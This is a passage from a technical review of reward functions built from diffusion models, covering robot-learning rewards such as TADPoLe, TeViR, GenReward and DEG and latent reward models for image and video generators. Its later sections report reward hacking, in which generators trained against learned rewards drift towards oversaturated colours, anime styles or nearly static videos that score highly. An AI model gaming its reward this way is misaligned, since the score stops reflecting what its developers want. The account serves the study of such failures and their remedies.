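Finally, Nuti and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with Safe Stable Diffusion, which has the same weights but steers its samples away from undesirable content. They used prompts from a collection designed to provoke unsafe images. The learned reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90 per cent accuracy. In the batches they inspected, the highest-rated images were harmless and the lowest-rated ones were typically disturbing. It is less certain how well the reward detects harm than how well it separates the models, because Safe Stable Diffusion's images may also differ in other ways, and the researchers judged harmfulness only by looking at examples.

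### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

A relative reward for whole trajectories leaves one constant unknown. Many diffusion models in robotics are policies, however, and model only the action a given the state s. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, extract a reward from such a policy. If the expert maximises reward while staying close to a reference policy μ, then

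∇_a log π(a | s) − ∇_a log μ(a | s) = ∇_a Q(s, a) / η

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and η sets how strongly the expert keeps to μ. If μ chooses actions uniformly, its gradient is zero and a single diffusion model is enough.

This equation compares actions within a state but not states with each other. Adding 100 to the value of every action in one state leaves all the gradients unchanged, so every state now has its own unknown offset. The method, LFIRL, chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small along recorded transitions and sets the value to zero where an episode has ended. This is a sensible guess, but the expert's choice of actions cannot confirm it. It seems to help, since results were worse on every task without the offset. Across six tasks, the rank correlation between LFIRL's reward and the true reward averaged 0.85, compared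 with 0.76 for DIFO and 0.71 for DRAIL.

Ji and colleagues avoid the swirl problem by training a network that outputs a single number, an energy. The negative gradient of this energy serves as the score, so the preferences can never form a cycle. The offsets remain, however, and when they used the raw energy as a reward on two robot-arm tasks, learning stalled early, which they attribute to agents staying in common states. They then subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. With this centred reward, agents did almost as well as with a hand-written dense reward, and adding the true success signal worked best.

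Their explanation is that the centred reward depends on transitions between states, but the formula contains only the current state and action. Centring removes the offset, but the reward may still favour some states over others, because a good action earns more where random actions would be disastrous. In principle, an agent could collect more reward by staying in states where precision matters.

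### TADPoLe: the difference a prompt makes

All these methods need demonstrations of the task. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the demonstrations with a text prompt. Its method, TADPoLe, compares a frozen Stable Diffusion model's predictions with and without a prompt such as "a person kneeling". Image generators use the same difference to follow prompts.

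After each action, the simulator renders a frame. TADPoLe adds noise e to get x_t and runs the model twice, once with the prompt y and once without. It then computes two terms:

r_align = ‖e_θ(x_t, t, y) − e_θ(x_t, t)‖²

r_rec = ‖e_θ(x_t, t) − e‖² − ‖e_θ(x_t, t, y) − e‖²

The first measures how much the prompt changes the prediction, and the second how much the prompt improves it. The reward is

r = symlog(w_1 r_align) + symlog(w_2 r_rec)

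where symlog(z) = sign(z) · ln(1 + |z|), which compresses large values but keeps their sign. The weights are w_1 = 2000 and w_2 = 200.

The second term is closely related to the relative reward. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for ideal denoisers, averaging this term over noise, summing over all noise levels and halving the result gives log p(x | y) − log p(x). Images that fit the prompt correspond to the expert data, and images in general correspond to the base. The paper also shows that the first term gives the same total on average over matching pairs of images and captions. But the first term is a square, so it cannot become negative when an image fits the prompt badly.

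Suppose the distribution is N(0, 1) without the prompt and N(2, 1) with it, and noise is added with a_t = 0.5. Then r_align is 1 for every x, while r_rec is x − 1 on average. This means r_align gives x = 2 and x = −10 the same score. In general, r_align measures the steepness of the relative reward rather than its value.

Surprisingly, then, TADPoLe depends mainly on r_align. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two weights, the true return of a simulated humanoid trained to walk fell from 226 to 2.7, although performance at standing hardly declined. One possible reason is that r_rec is noisier. In the Gaussian example, it has a standard deviation of 1 for a single draw, while r_align does not vary. Kong and colleagues also found the squared difference generally more useful. On a test of matching images to captions that describe relations between objects, it was correct 69.1 per cent of the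 time, compared with 50.0 per cent for an earlier method based on denoising error.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a prompt changes the prediction most when the model can recognise something relevant in the noisy frame, which depends on the noise level. With little noise, both predictions restore the frame, and with a lot of noise, both generate a general layout. They therefore use levels between 400 and 500 out of 1,000, where example frames that matched the prompt scored clearly higher than those that did not.

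Single frames are not enough to judge walking, so a video version of the method uses a text-to-video model to score short windows of frames. Each frame's reward is the average score of all the windows that contain it.

### What TADPoLe achieved

The main rival, VLM-RM, rewards the similarity between the frame and the prompt according to CLIP. For walking, Luo and colleagues built a video version of it. The table gives the average true return of the trained policies:

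| Task | TADPoLe | VLM-RM or its video version | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 254 | 247 | 288 |
| Humanoid walking | 146 | 26 | 275 |
| Dog walking | 60 | 15 | 280 |

The two perform almost equally well on standing. TADPoLe does much better on walking, but still falls far short of the true reward. On the dog task, a reward function written by a language model with access to the simulator's joint and speed readings reached 63. The dog trained with that function barely moved its feet, while TADPoLe's took steps.

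No true reward exists for poses such as kneeling or doing the splits, so 25 paid participants watched a video from each policy. A majority accepted TADPoLe's result on all four of these prompts, with approval between 60 and 84 per cent. A majority accepted VLM-RM's result on two. Participants also found TADPoLe's movements more natural in every head-to-head comparison.

The policies needed no demonstrations, but the method benefited from true rewards during its design. Luo and colleagues chose the weights based on how well the humanoid stood and walked, and for the walking tasks they reported the best result from several window lengths. They also gave the simulated world green grass and a blue sky.

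Adding TADPoLe's reward to the true success signal lowered average success on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks from 60.7 to 50.6 per cent. That was still twice the rate of VLM-RM, which also received the success signal. TADPoLe raised success on one difficult task, opening a door, from 0 to 40 per cent, but lowered it on closing a window from 93 to 30 per cent. VIPER and Diffusion Reward also hurt performance in the DiTaR study.

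Luo and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They have little control over how much each word of the prompt counts, so an agent may stand still because the picture already matches the noun. With "a dog walking", for example, every frame shows a dog. The same prompt can also lead to different behaviour in different runs, because the method draws fresh noise at every step. In Meta-World, the success rate for opening the door had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across ten runs, so some runs learned the task and others did not learn it at all.

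Part of the difficulty is that a general video model's training data contains few simulated robots. In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the model behind the video version in several ways. Fine-tuning the image part on 20 still pictures of each body raised the humanoid's walking return from 146 to 175 and the dog's from 60 to 118. On nine Meta-World tasks, success rose from 39.8 per cent with the unadapted model to 68.3 per cent with the best adaptation, which left the large model frozen and combined its predictions with those of a small model trained on robot videos, even though seven of the nine tasks were missing from those videos. Results still varied between runs. For opening a door, average success over three runs was 65.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 56.8, which is about what two nearly perfect runs and one complete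 failure would give.

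## Rewards from comparison with a generated goal video

TADPoLe rates each frame against a prompt, but its diffusion model never generates a picture of the finished task. A more literal approach is to generate a video of success first, then reward the agent for resembling it. The method has four steps:

1. Give a video model the first frame of the episode and a written description of the task.
2. Let it generate a short video in which the task succeeds.
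3. Use an encoder to turn the generated frames and the agent's own frames into feature vectors (lists of numbers).
4. Reward the agent for the similarity between the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The generated video covers the whole task instead of only the next frame. But the reward depends on both the video and the comparison, and either can go wrong on its own.

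### TeViR: progress along eight frames

TeViR, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to Diffusion Reward, generates eight frames per episode, numbered 0 to 7. Each frame combines three camera views, because the arm often hides the object from one camera. The similarity S(h) between the agent's current frame and generated frame h is a weighted average over the views.

An agent should not skip a necessary stage, such as grasping a door handle before pulling. TeViR therefore keeps a count M of the generated frames that the agent has reached so far. At each step it does the following:

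1. Among frames 0 to M − 1, find the frame h* that is most similar to the agent's current frame.
2. Pay a distance reward of S(h*).
3. Pay a progress reward of 0.125 h*, plus 1 if S(7) exceeds a threshold θ.
4. If the similarity to frame M − 1 is at least θ, raise M by one, so that the next frame becomes available.

Suppose M is 5, θ is 0.8, and the agent's frame is most similar to frame 4, with a similarity of 0.85. The agent earns 0.85 + 0.125 × 4 = 1.35, and frame 5 becomes available. A novelty bonus completes the reward. (The printed algorithm starts with M = 0, which leaves no frames to search, so a reimplementation should start at 1.)

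The distance reward alone can't guide the agent. A robot that never moves keeps matching frame 0 almost perfectly, so it earns close to 1 at every step. This may be why policies often failed to learn when Chen and colleagues removed the progress reward. The bonus for frame 7 has a different weakness. It doesn't depend on M, so any scene that looks enough like the final frame earns it, whatever happened before.

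A variant called TeViR+ replaces that bonus with the true success reward, whereas TeViR itself uses no true reward. In the eight-task test where VIPER and Diffusion Reward mostly failed without the true reward, TeViR did best on every task, ahead of RoboCLIP as well. Chen and colleagues report an average gain in success of 49.1 per cent. On another set of eight tasks, TeViR+ learned faster than agents trained on Diffusion Reward or on the success reward alone.

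On a real robot arm, TeViR+ reached 100 per cent success on two tasks, compared with 65 and 90 per cent for the success reward alone. Chen and colleagues list this among the gains made without environmental rewards, but TeViR+ includes an environmental reward for success, which in this experiment came from an image classifier trained to recognise success.

The video model needed 30 expert videos per camera view for each task and trained for about 20 hours on a single A6000 graphics card. TeViR replaces a hand-written reward, but someone still has to set θ and the weights of the three views by hand. In simulation, θ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, and the view weights differed between tasks. Opening a drawer needed more weight on the close-up, and closing a window needed more on the view from above.

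### GenReward: a whole video and one goal frame

In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a much larger generator, CogVideoX-5B, on robot videos and derive two rewards from its output.

The first reward compares whole videos. GenReward takes 16 evenly spaced frames from the goal video and 16 from everything the agent has done so far. CogVideoX's encoder compresses each set, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two encodings.

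The second reward concerns a single goal frame, the one that CLIP rates as closest to the task description. DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, turns this frame into a goal vector g. GenReward then estimates how much time the agent will spend at the goal in future if it takes action a in state s. It uses a forward-backward representation, which consists of two networks. F encodes the state, the action and the goal being pursued, and B encodes the state to be reached. The reward is the product

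r_FB = F(s, a, g) · B(g)

The score should be high when the action makes the goal more likely later, even if the current frame looks nothing like the goal. The two networks train for the first 100,000 steps and then stay frozen.

If trained perfectly on the printed loss, these networks would give every action the same reward. The standard loss has a term that raises the product for the state the agent reached next. The printed loss puts the goal image in place of that state, whichever state the agent reached. If m is the product at one step and m′ the product at the next, minimising the printed loss gives m = 1 + γm′, whose solution is m = 1 / (1 − γ) everywhere. The experiments may have used the standard loss, but it is worth checking the loss before reimplementing the method.

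GenReward always keeps the environment's own reward:

r = r_env + 0.01 r_video + 0.00001 r_FB

The two learned terms apply only every 128 steps, and MetaWorld episodes last 256 steps. The video term can therefore add at most 0.02 to an episode's total reward.

Even so, the reported gains are large. The learner was DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. Compared with the dense reward alone, GenReward raised its return from 193 to 582 on picking an object out of a hole, from 398 to 822 on bin picking, and from 154 to 814 on placing an object on a shelf. Agents trained with TADPoLe did worst, and on bin picking they never touched the puck. With Diffusion Reward, the agent grasped the puck but carried it away from the target.

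In further tests, Wang and colleagues used DrQ-v2, a simpler learner. The first two rows give returns, and the last two give success rates in per cent. The environment's reward was sparse for the reaching task and dense for the others.

| Task | Environment reward only | RoboCLIP | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 640 | 695 | 28 | 782 |
| Hopper, standing | 646 | 589 | 776 | 821 |
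| Adroit door | 60 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| MetaWorld reaching | 25 | 45 | 60 | 85 |

A term worth at most 0.02 per episode seems too small to help raise a return by hundreds. Wang and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed either learned term or changed its weight. But the spread they give for the main MetaWorld results is over ten episodes, which may not capture how much separate training runs differ.

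Fine-tuning the generator took seven days on 16 A100 graphics cards, or about 2,700 card-hours. After that, the reward added little to training time. A million steps took 106 hours, compared with 102 for the dense reward alone and 109 for Diffusion Reward.

### When the goal video is wrong

Both groups ran tests with deliberately bad goal videos. Chen and colleagues replaced some of TeViR's generated frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, and ran the same test on UniPi, which derives actions directly from a generated video. The table gives success rates in per cent. One frame in eight is 12.5 per cent of the video.

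| Wrong frames | TeViR, pressing a handle | TeViR, closing a window | UniPi, pressing a handle | UniPi, closing a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| One of eight | 86.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Two of eight | 26.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

A policy that learns by trial and error tolerates a bad video better than one that copies the video. Chen and colleagues conclude that TeViR still guides the policy well with one wrong frame, but on the window task that frame lowered success by 40 percentage points. The counting rule may partly explain the drop. If the agent can never match frame 4, M stops at 5 and the later frames never become available. TeViR was less sensitive to random noise, and success stayed at 90 per cent or more until the noise exceeded 1 per cent of the signal's power.

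Wang and colleagues trained an agent with GenReward, using videos in which objects teleport. On a pick-and-place task, its return was 574, compared with 796 for ordinary generated videos and 454 for the dense reward alone. They took this as a sign that the agent benefits even from flawed videos. It could also mean that part of the gain has little to do with what the video shows. A goal video of an unrelated task would help separate these explanations, but they did not try one.

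GenReward's goal videos normally show the wrong object or a different robot. The agent is a simulated arm, while the main goal videos imitate recordings of a real robot from another dataset. For the pick-and-place task, the prompt was "pick up the blue fork", although the agent's scene has no fork. Returns still rose, so this kind of mismatch does not rule out improvement when the agent also receives the true reward. The mismatch could matter much more without the true reward, but GenReward has not been tested that way.

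The choice of goal frame can also go wrong. In a generated video of a robot picking up an apple, CLIP selected a frame in which the gripper had not fully grasped the apple. The agent trained with this frame still outperformed one trained on the original reward. On the walking task, using a randomly chosen frame reduced the return from 782 to 663, close to the 640 achieved with the environment's reward alone.

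Neither paper reports a failure caused by pace, but GenReward's formula could cause one. Its 16 frames are evenly spaced, so if an agent waits for the first half of an episode and then works perfectly, most of its frames are compared with the wrong moments in the goal video. TeViR moves to the next goal frame only when the agent has matched the current one, so its comparison does not penalise a slow agent.

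### When the arm matches but the object has not moved

A more basic problem is that an agent can resemble a good goal video without completing the task. When a drawer opens, for example, most of the picture does not change. Suppose the table, the walls and the arm account for 95 per cent of the squared length of each feature vector, and the rest, which encodes the drawer, is completely different in the agent's frame and the goal frame. The cosine similarity is still 0.95, which is above every threshold TeViR uses.

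Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Without the true reward, TeViR was less stable and did not reach full success on some tasks, such as pressing a button. They attribute this to policies settling on behaviour that only approximated the generated video.

In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce DEG, a method that fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter video model on three to five expert clips per task and generates a new goal video for each episode. They found that DINOv3, the encoder GenReward uses, barely separated different frames of the same task, so they train a small encoder on the expert clips to separate them better.

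DEG then gives the agent two rewards. The coarse reward is the increase in similarity to the current target frame since the previous step, and the target moves on once similarity passes a loose threshold, usually 0.85. The fine reward is given once per frame for matching any later frame at a strict threshold, usually 0.98, so the agent can skip a frame it cannot match. Unlike in TeViR, an agent that stands still gets nothing from either reward.

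With only the coarse reward, the policy learned the arm's overall path but failed to engage the drawer. Using both rewards and no true reward, DEG clearly outperformed TeViR, VIPER, Diffusion Reward and RoboCLIP on 10 of 12 MetaWorld tasks within 500,000 steps. Its main drawback is slow video generation.

*GenFlowRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates the path of points on the object instead of a video, and rewards the agent when the real object follows a similar path. Because this term ignores the arm, it avoids the mismatch between robot bodies, and moving the arm earns nothing from it unless the object moves as predicted. GenFlowRL outperformed VIPER and Diffusion Reward on difficult MetaWorld tasks. However, its full reward also includes the gripper's distance from the object and a true signal of task completion, so it needs information that a camera does not directly provide.

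Generated goals still worked less well than real ones. The method folded cloth successfully 95 per cent of the time when it followed a path from an expert demonstration, and 80 per cent of the time when it followed a generated path.

### Checking the result, or checking the goal

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, keep DEG's reward but add a check by a vision-language model. They observed that DEG's reward differed little between successful attempts and failures in which the arm moved in much the same way. Their method, VLMeg, finds the frame in each episode that looks most like the end of the goal video. If the similarity is at least 0.95, VLMeg gives GPT-5.5 that frame, the first frame of the episode and the last frame of the goal video. If GPT-5.5 classifies the task as complete, VLMeg adds 10 to the reward at every step of the episode.

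The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the generated frame. On a set of images of a robot closing a tap, accuracy was 100 per cent with reference frames and 42 per cent without. When the arm was far from the expert's position, the judge recognised only 20 per cent of successes, which is why VLMeg selects the closest frame.

Without using any true reward, VLMeg outperformed five reward methods based on vision-language models on 12 MetaWorld tasks. A run of 300,000 steps took 6.6 hours, including 3.1 for video generation. VLMeg checks the agent's behaviour against the goal video but does not check that the video is right. If the video ended with the tap half closed, both the similarity test and the judge would use a bad reference. Liu, Jiang and colleagues do not report such a case.

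Work on robot planning has gone further in checking the video itself. Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *NovaPlan*, generate several videos for each action and have a vision-language model check four things in order:

- The intended object moves.
- Nothing deforms or appears from nowhere.
- The object's tracked motion matches the command.
- The final frame achieves the subgoal.

With all the checks, the system selected a valid video 98.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 42.4 per cent when the model was given the frames but not the tracked motion, because a video can end in the right place after an impossible motion. Such a video would distort TeViR's reward, which rewards matching the intermediate frames, but might not affect a reward based only on the goal frame.

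Even these checks have limits. Fu and colleagues found that only one video model, Veo 3.1, could generate feasible videos for every stage of a difficult assembly task, and it often needed repeated attempts. *RoboCurate* (2026), which filters generated videos for use as training data, reports that asking a vision-language model whether a video looks physically plausible was not enough to select useful data. Its filter also replays the associated actions in a simulator and compares the result with the video.

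*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) repairs the video's plan instead of rejecting it, by searching for actions that follow the video as closely as a learned model of the environment allows. A reward could use the resulting feasible path as its goal, but so far the method has been used only for planning. NovaPlan's checks have not been tried on reward videos either, and they would add time. NovaPlan takes about 40 seconds to plan each action, including video generation. At one goal video per episode, that would be about 11 hours per thousand episodes.

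## Reward models built on image and video diffusion backbones

Most of the rewards described so far trained robots or simulated bodies, but developers also use rewards to improve image and video generators. Since 2025, several groups have built reward models for this purpose from diffusion models. In this setting, the generator is the policy, its state is the partly denoised picture and the prompt, and its action is the next denoising step. The reward model is usually a separate copy of a diffusion model's layers (its backbone) with a small output head that learns from human judgements. In some systems, the policy and the reward model share parameters.

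### Why a judge of finished pixels is awkward

In most image and video generators, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in that grid, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The usual reward models, such as PickScore and HPSv2, accept only pixels. Both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences.

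To rate a half-denoised latent with a reward model trained on sharp images, a developer has to predict the clean latent, decode it and rate the resulting picture. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, point out that this is slow and that the early ratings are unreliable. When the latent is still mostly noise, the predicted picture is blurry, unlike the training images. These reward models usually don't receive the noise level as an input either, so they can't allow for the blur. An earlier method, Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), therefore skipped the noisiest quarter of the process, when the layout of the picture forms.

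Video needs more memory than images. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a generator on all 81 decoded frames of each video and ran out of memory. Their pixel-based comparison method therefore rated only the first frame, which contains no motion.

### Putting an output head on a diffusion backbone

Preference training starts with people who see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, described earlier, turns the difference between two ratings into a probability. If r_w is the rating of the winner and r_l that of the loser, training minimises

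loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

If the winner's rating is 1.2 and the loser's is 0.4, the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the ratings swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

The reward model feeds the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt into the diffusion backbone. It combines features from the backbone's internal layers into a single vector, which the output head turns into a rating, and ignores the backbone's noise prediction. The backbone can already handle every noise level because its original training required it. Mi and colleagues found that a simple head on a frozen video backbone could separate good motion from bad with 78.8 per cent accuracy, the same as VideoAlign, a vision-language model trained to rate videos.

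People judge finished pictures, but the reward model must also rate noisy ones. The three designs below all reuse the clean picture's label at every noise level and differ in how they handle the resulting errors.

### Latent Preference Optimization

Zhang, Da and colleagues built the first of these, the latent reward model (LRM), on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It computes a visual vector V from the generator's layers and a text vector T from the prompt, and the rating is

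r = τ · cos(V, T)

where τ is a learned scale. To make the rating depend more on the prompt, they run the middle layers with and without it and amplify the difference, much as image generators do when they follow a prompt.

Zhang, Da and colleagues took their training data from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. Nearly half of the winning images had a lower aesthetic rating than the losers, and about 40 per cent matched the prompt less well according to CLIP. An image may win for its fine detail despite having a worse layout. Heavy noise hides that detail, so the winner may be the worse of the two once noise is added. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on two measures of prompt matching and not much worse on aesthetics. This left about 169,000 of the 512,000 pairs that had a clear winner.

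The filter also affected what the reward model measured. A stricter rule on aesthetics raised the correlation between the model's preferences and aesthetic ratings from 0.11 to 0.49, while a looser rule made it slightly negative. So pixel-based judges had a large influence on the finished model's ratings, even though the model itself works without pixels.

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) then uses the model to train a generator:

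1. From one noisy latent x_{t+1}, the generator samples four possible next latents.
2. The LRM rates all four directly, without decoding them.
3. If the best and the worst differ by enough, they become a winner x_w and a loser x_l.
4. The generator trains to make the winner more probable and the loser less so.

The loss for the last step is

loss = −ln σ( β ln[p_θ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)] − β ln[p_θ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l)] )

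Here p_θ is the probability of the step under the generator being trained, p_ref is its probability under the original generator, and β controls how much the two generators may differ.

On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, LPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.6 to 48.4 per cent and SDXL from 49.4 to 59.3. Training SDXL with LPO took 92 A100 hours, including training the reward model, compared with 234 for SPO and 2,560 for Diffusion-DPO, which learns directly from human choices without a reward model.

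The early steps mattered most. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on the noisiest quarter of the process gave 48.3 per cent on GenEval, almost the full gain. Training only on the cleanest quarter gave 40.1 per cent, below the original model's score. Fewer pairs passed the threshold at low noise, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it supports using a reward model that can rate early steps.

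The main restriction is that the reward model and the generator must use the same encoder. Training with an LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the result of the newer version 2.1, which shares its encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0 per cent. SDXL uses a different encoder, and training it with the same LRM lowered its result from 49.4 to 40.9 per cent.

### A reward model for motion in video

Mi and colleagues used the first eight of the 40 transformer blocks in Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. A small attention layer summarises the features of the whole video in one vector, and the head turns this into a rating. Professional annotators labelled generated videos of people as good or bad, so training used single videos instead of pairs. With y = 1 for a good video and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

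−y ln σ(r) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(r))

When each training video received a random amount of noise, accuracy averaged 84.2 per cent across all noise levels, compared with 78.8 per cent for VideoAlign and 77.0 per cent for VideoPhy, both vision-language judges.

That comparison favours the diffusion backbone, because it was trained on about 23,500 videos of the same kind as the test videos. The vision-language judges had no such training, though Mi and colleagues gave each one the threshold that worked best on the test set. On videos from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, their model's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent, while a version trained on videos from those generators reached 85.6 per cent. The drop was largest at low noise. Mi and colleagues suggest that nearly clean latents contain fine textures specific to each generator, and that the reward model had learned those of Wan2.1.

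Because the rating is a smooth function of the latent, its gradient can be used to train the generator. The generator denoises from pure noise to a randomly chosen noise level, and the reward model rates the result. The gradient of the rating then passes back through the last denoising step into the generator's parameters. It gives the direction in which each latent value should change to raise the rating, so each update uses much more information than the rating alone. These updates alternate with ordinary training on real videos, which limits how far the generator can drift.

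The share of generated videos with noticeable motion rose from 22 to 68 per cent on the paper's own test prompts, and the share of frames without visible errors in human anatomy rose from 84 to 95 per cent. In 2,250 comparisons, 30 participants also preferred the results to those of three other training methods. An update took 51 seconds, compared with 72 for the pixel-based method. It used 67 gigabytes of memory, compared with 55, but covered 81 frames instead of one.

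### DiNa-LRM: less certainty at higher noise

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, handle the problem of noisy labels through the loss. They start from the Thurstone model, in which a person's impression of an image is its true rating plus some random error. Their method, DiNa-LRM, makes this error larger when the image contains more noise:

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / sqrt(2 v(t)) ), with v(t) = 2t² + 0.01

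Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the noise level t runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. If the ratings of two images differ by 0.5, the formula puts the chance that a human chooses the higher-rated one at 99.98 per cent when t = 0, 73 per cent when t = 0.4 and 62 per cent when t = 0.8.

Ratings from different noise levels are therefore not comparable, because the same confidence requires a larger gap between the two ratings at high noise. The average gap between winners and losers grew from 0.27 at almost no noise to 1.41 at t = 0.8.

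DiNa-LRM uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with about two billion parameters, and trained on 800,000 human comparisons. This is how often it and other reward models agreed with people, averaged over four test collections:

| Reward model | Built on | Agreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model, 7 billion parameters | 74.8 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model, 7 billion parameters | 72.8 |
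| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels combined | Diffusion model | 72.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | Diffusion model | 71.5 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 69.5 |
| LRM | Diffusion model (SDXL) | 61.7 |

The best vision-language model is therefore still slightly ahead. The LRM had done far better in its developers' own test on Pick-a-Pic, scoring 69.3 per cent against 71.9 for PickScore. The SDXL backbone cannot be the main reason for its poor result here, because DiNa-LRM reached 71.6 per cent on the same backbone. The gap between the two could come from the training objective, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or from the larger and newer set of comparisons. In their tests, tying the uncertainty to the noise level added only 0.8 percentage points when the model used one noise level, and about two when it combined three.

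Efficiency is the stronger argument for DiNa-LRM. Compared with HPSv3, it reduced peak memory during generator training by 51 per cent and the computation for the reward by 71 per cent. In a run of 150 updates, the generator also improved on PickScore, which was not used in training. But much longer training led to reward hacking. The generator began adding people the prompt had not mentioned and drifted towards an anime style, while PickScore stopped rising or fell.

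### What reward hacking looks like in images

Pixel-based reward models have the same weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, on several common rewards. HPS, a human preference score, led to glaring, oversaturated colours. Rewards that check whether the requested objects are present led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

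The reward models often failed to penalise these errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible error. HPS rated the error-free image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic scorer did so in 42 per cent. The object detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71 per cent of pairs. A generator could therefore make more of these errors without losing much reward.

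Training on HPS and the object detector together helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then added a reward from a vision-language model prompted to look for such errors. With HPS as the main reward, this raised an independent rating of realism from 0.45 to 0.58. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55 because the colours were less exaggerated.

A more common precaution is to penalize the KL divergence between the new generator and the original. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this mainly slows the process. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards.

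### Latent reward hacking in video

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen latent reward. They attached the reward head to the eighth block of the small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Without any restraint, the reward was close to its maximum after about 20 updates. The videos were blurry by update 15, had grid patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

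In a second run, the generator also kept training on existing videos, as Mi and colleagues had done, and the decline was slower. In this table, "moving" is the percentage of generated videos with noticeable motion, and image quality is an automatic measure from the VBench benchmark. The last two columns give the average ratings of 256 dataset videos and 256 generated videos at the same noise level.

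| Updates | Training reward | Moving | Image quality | Rating, dataset videos | Rating, generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

By the end, most of the videos were nearly static but received higher ratings than ever. The features of the generated videos had also moved closer together and outside the range of the dataset videos. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator had moved into a part of the feature space where the reward model had no training data, so the reward model's ratings there were meaningless.

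In the table, the generated videos already had ratings 0.12 higher than the dataset videos before the first update, and training roughly doubled the gap. This suggests that part of the error was there from the start.

Static videos also score misleadingly well on some of the usual checks, because nothing in them changes from frame to frame. VBench's measure of subject consistency rose from 96.4 to 97.6 during the same run. VIPER and Diffusion Reward favoured stillness for a similar reason, although the reward here comes from human preferences rather than predictability.

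### Updating the reward model alongside the generator

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, retrains the head as the generator changes, much as DIFO retrains its discriminator on the agent's behaviour. For each generator update, the head takes about ten training steps on

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_g) − 0.5 ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_g is the rating of a video made by the current generator, and r_w and r_l are the ratings of a preferred and a less-preferred dataset video for the same prompt. The first term lowers the ratings of generated videos relative to preferred dataset videos. With that term alone, the head could learn only to recognise generated videos, so the second term trains it to rank preferred dataset videos above less-preferred ones.

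Retraining alone did not prevent reward hacking. In one run, the share of moving videos rose from 68 to 90 per cent by step 300, then fell to 19 per cent by step 750. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to the generator's fixed target rating of 0.9. The head only weakly distinguished generated videos from dataset videos and rated both at about 0.55, so the generator could not reach the target and every update pushed it further.

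CoRe therefore uses a target that moves with the ratings. The reward part of the generator's loss is max(0, r_w − r_g), where r_w is the rating of the preferred dataset video and r_g is the rating of the generated video. It is zero once the generated video is rated at least as high as the preferred one, which happened on 44 per cent of updates. Two other terms keep the generator's features close to those of the preferred videos and continue its ordinary training.

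With the moving target, 69 per cent of videos still had motion at the end of a short run, compared with 57 per cent with the fixed target. The complete method raised the overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92. The run took about two hours on four H100 graphics cards.

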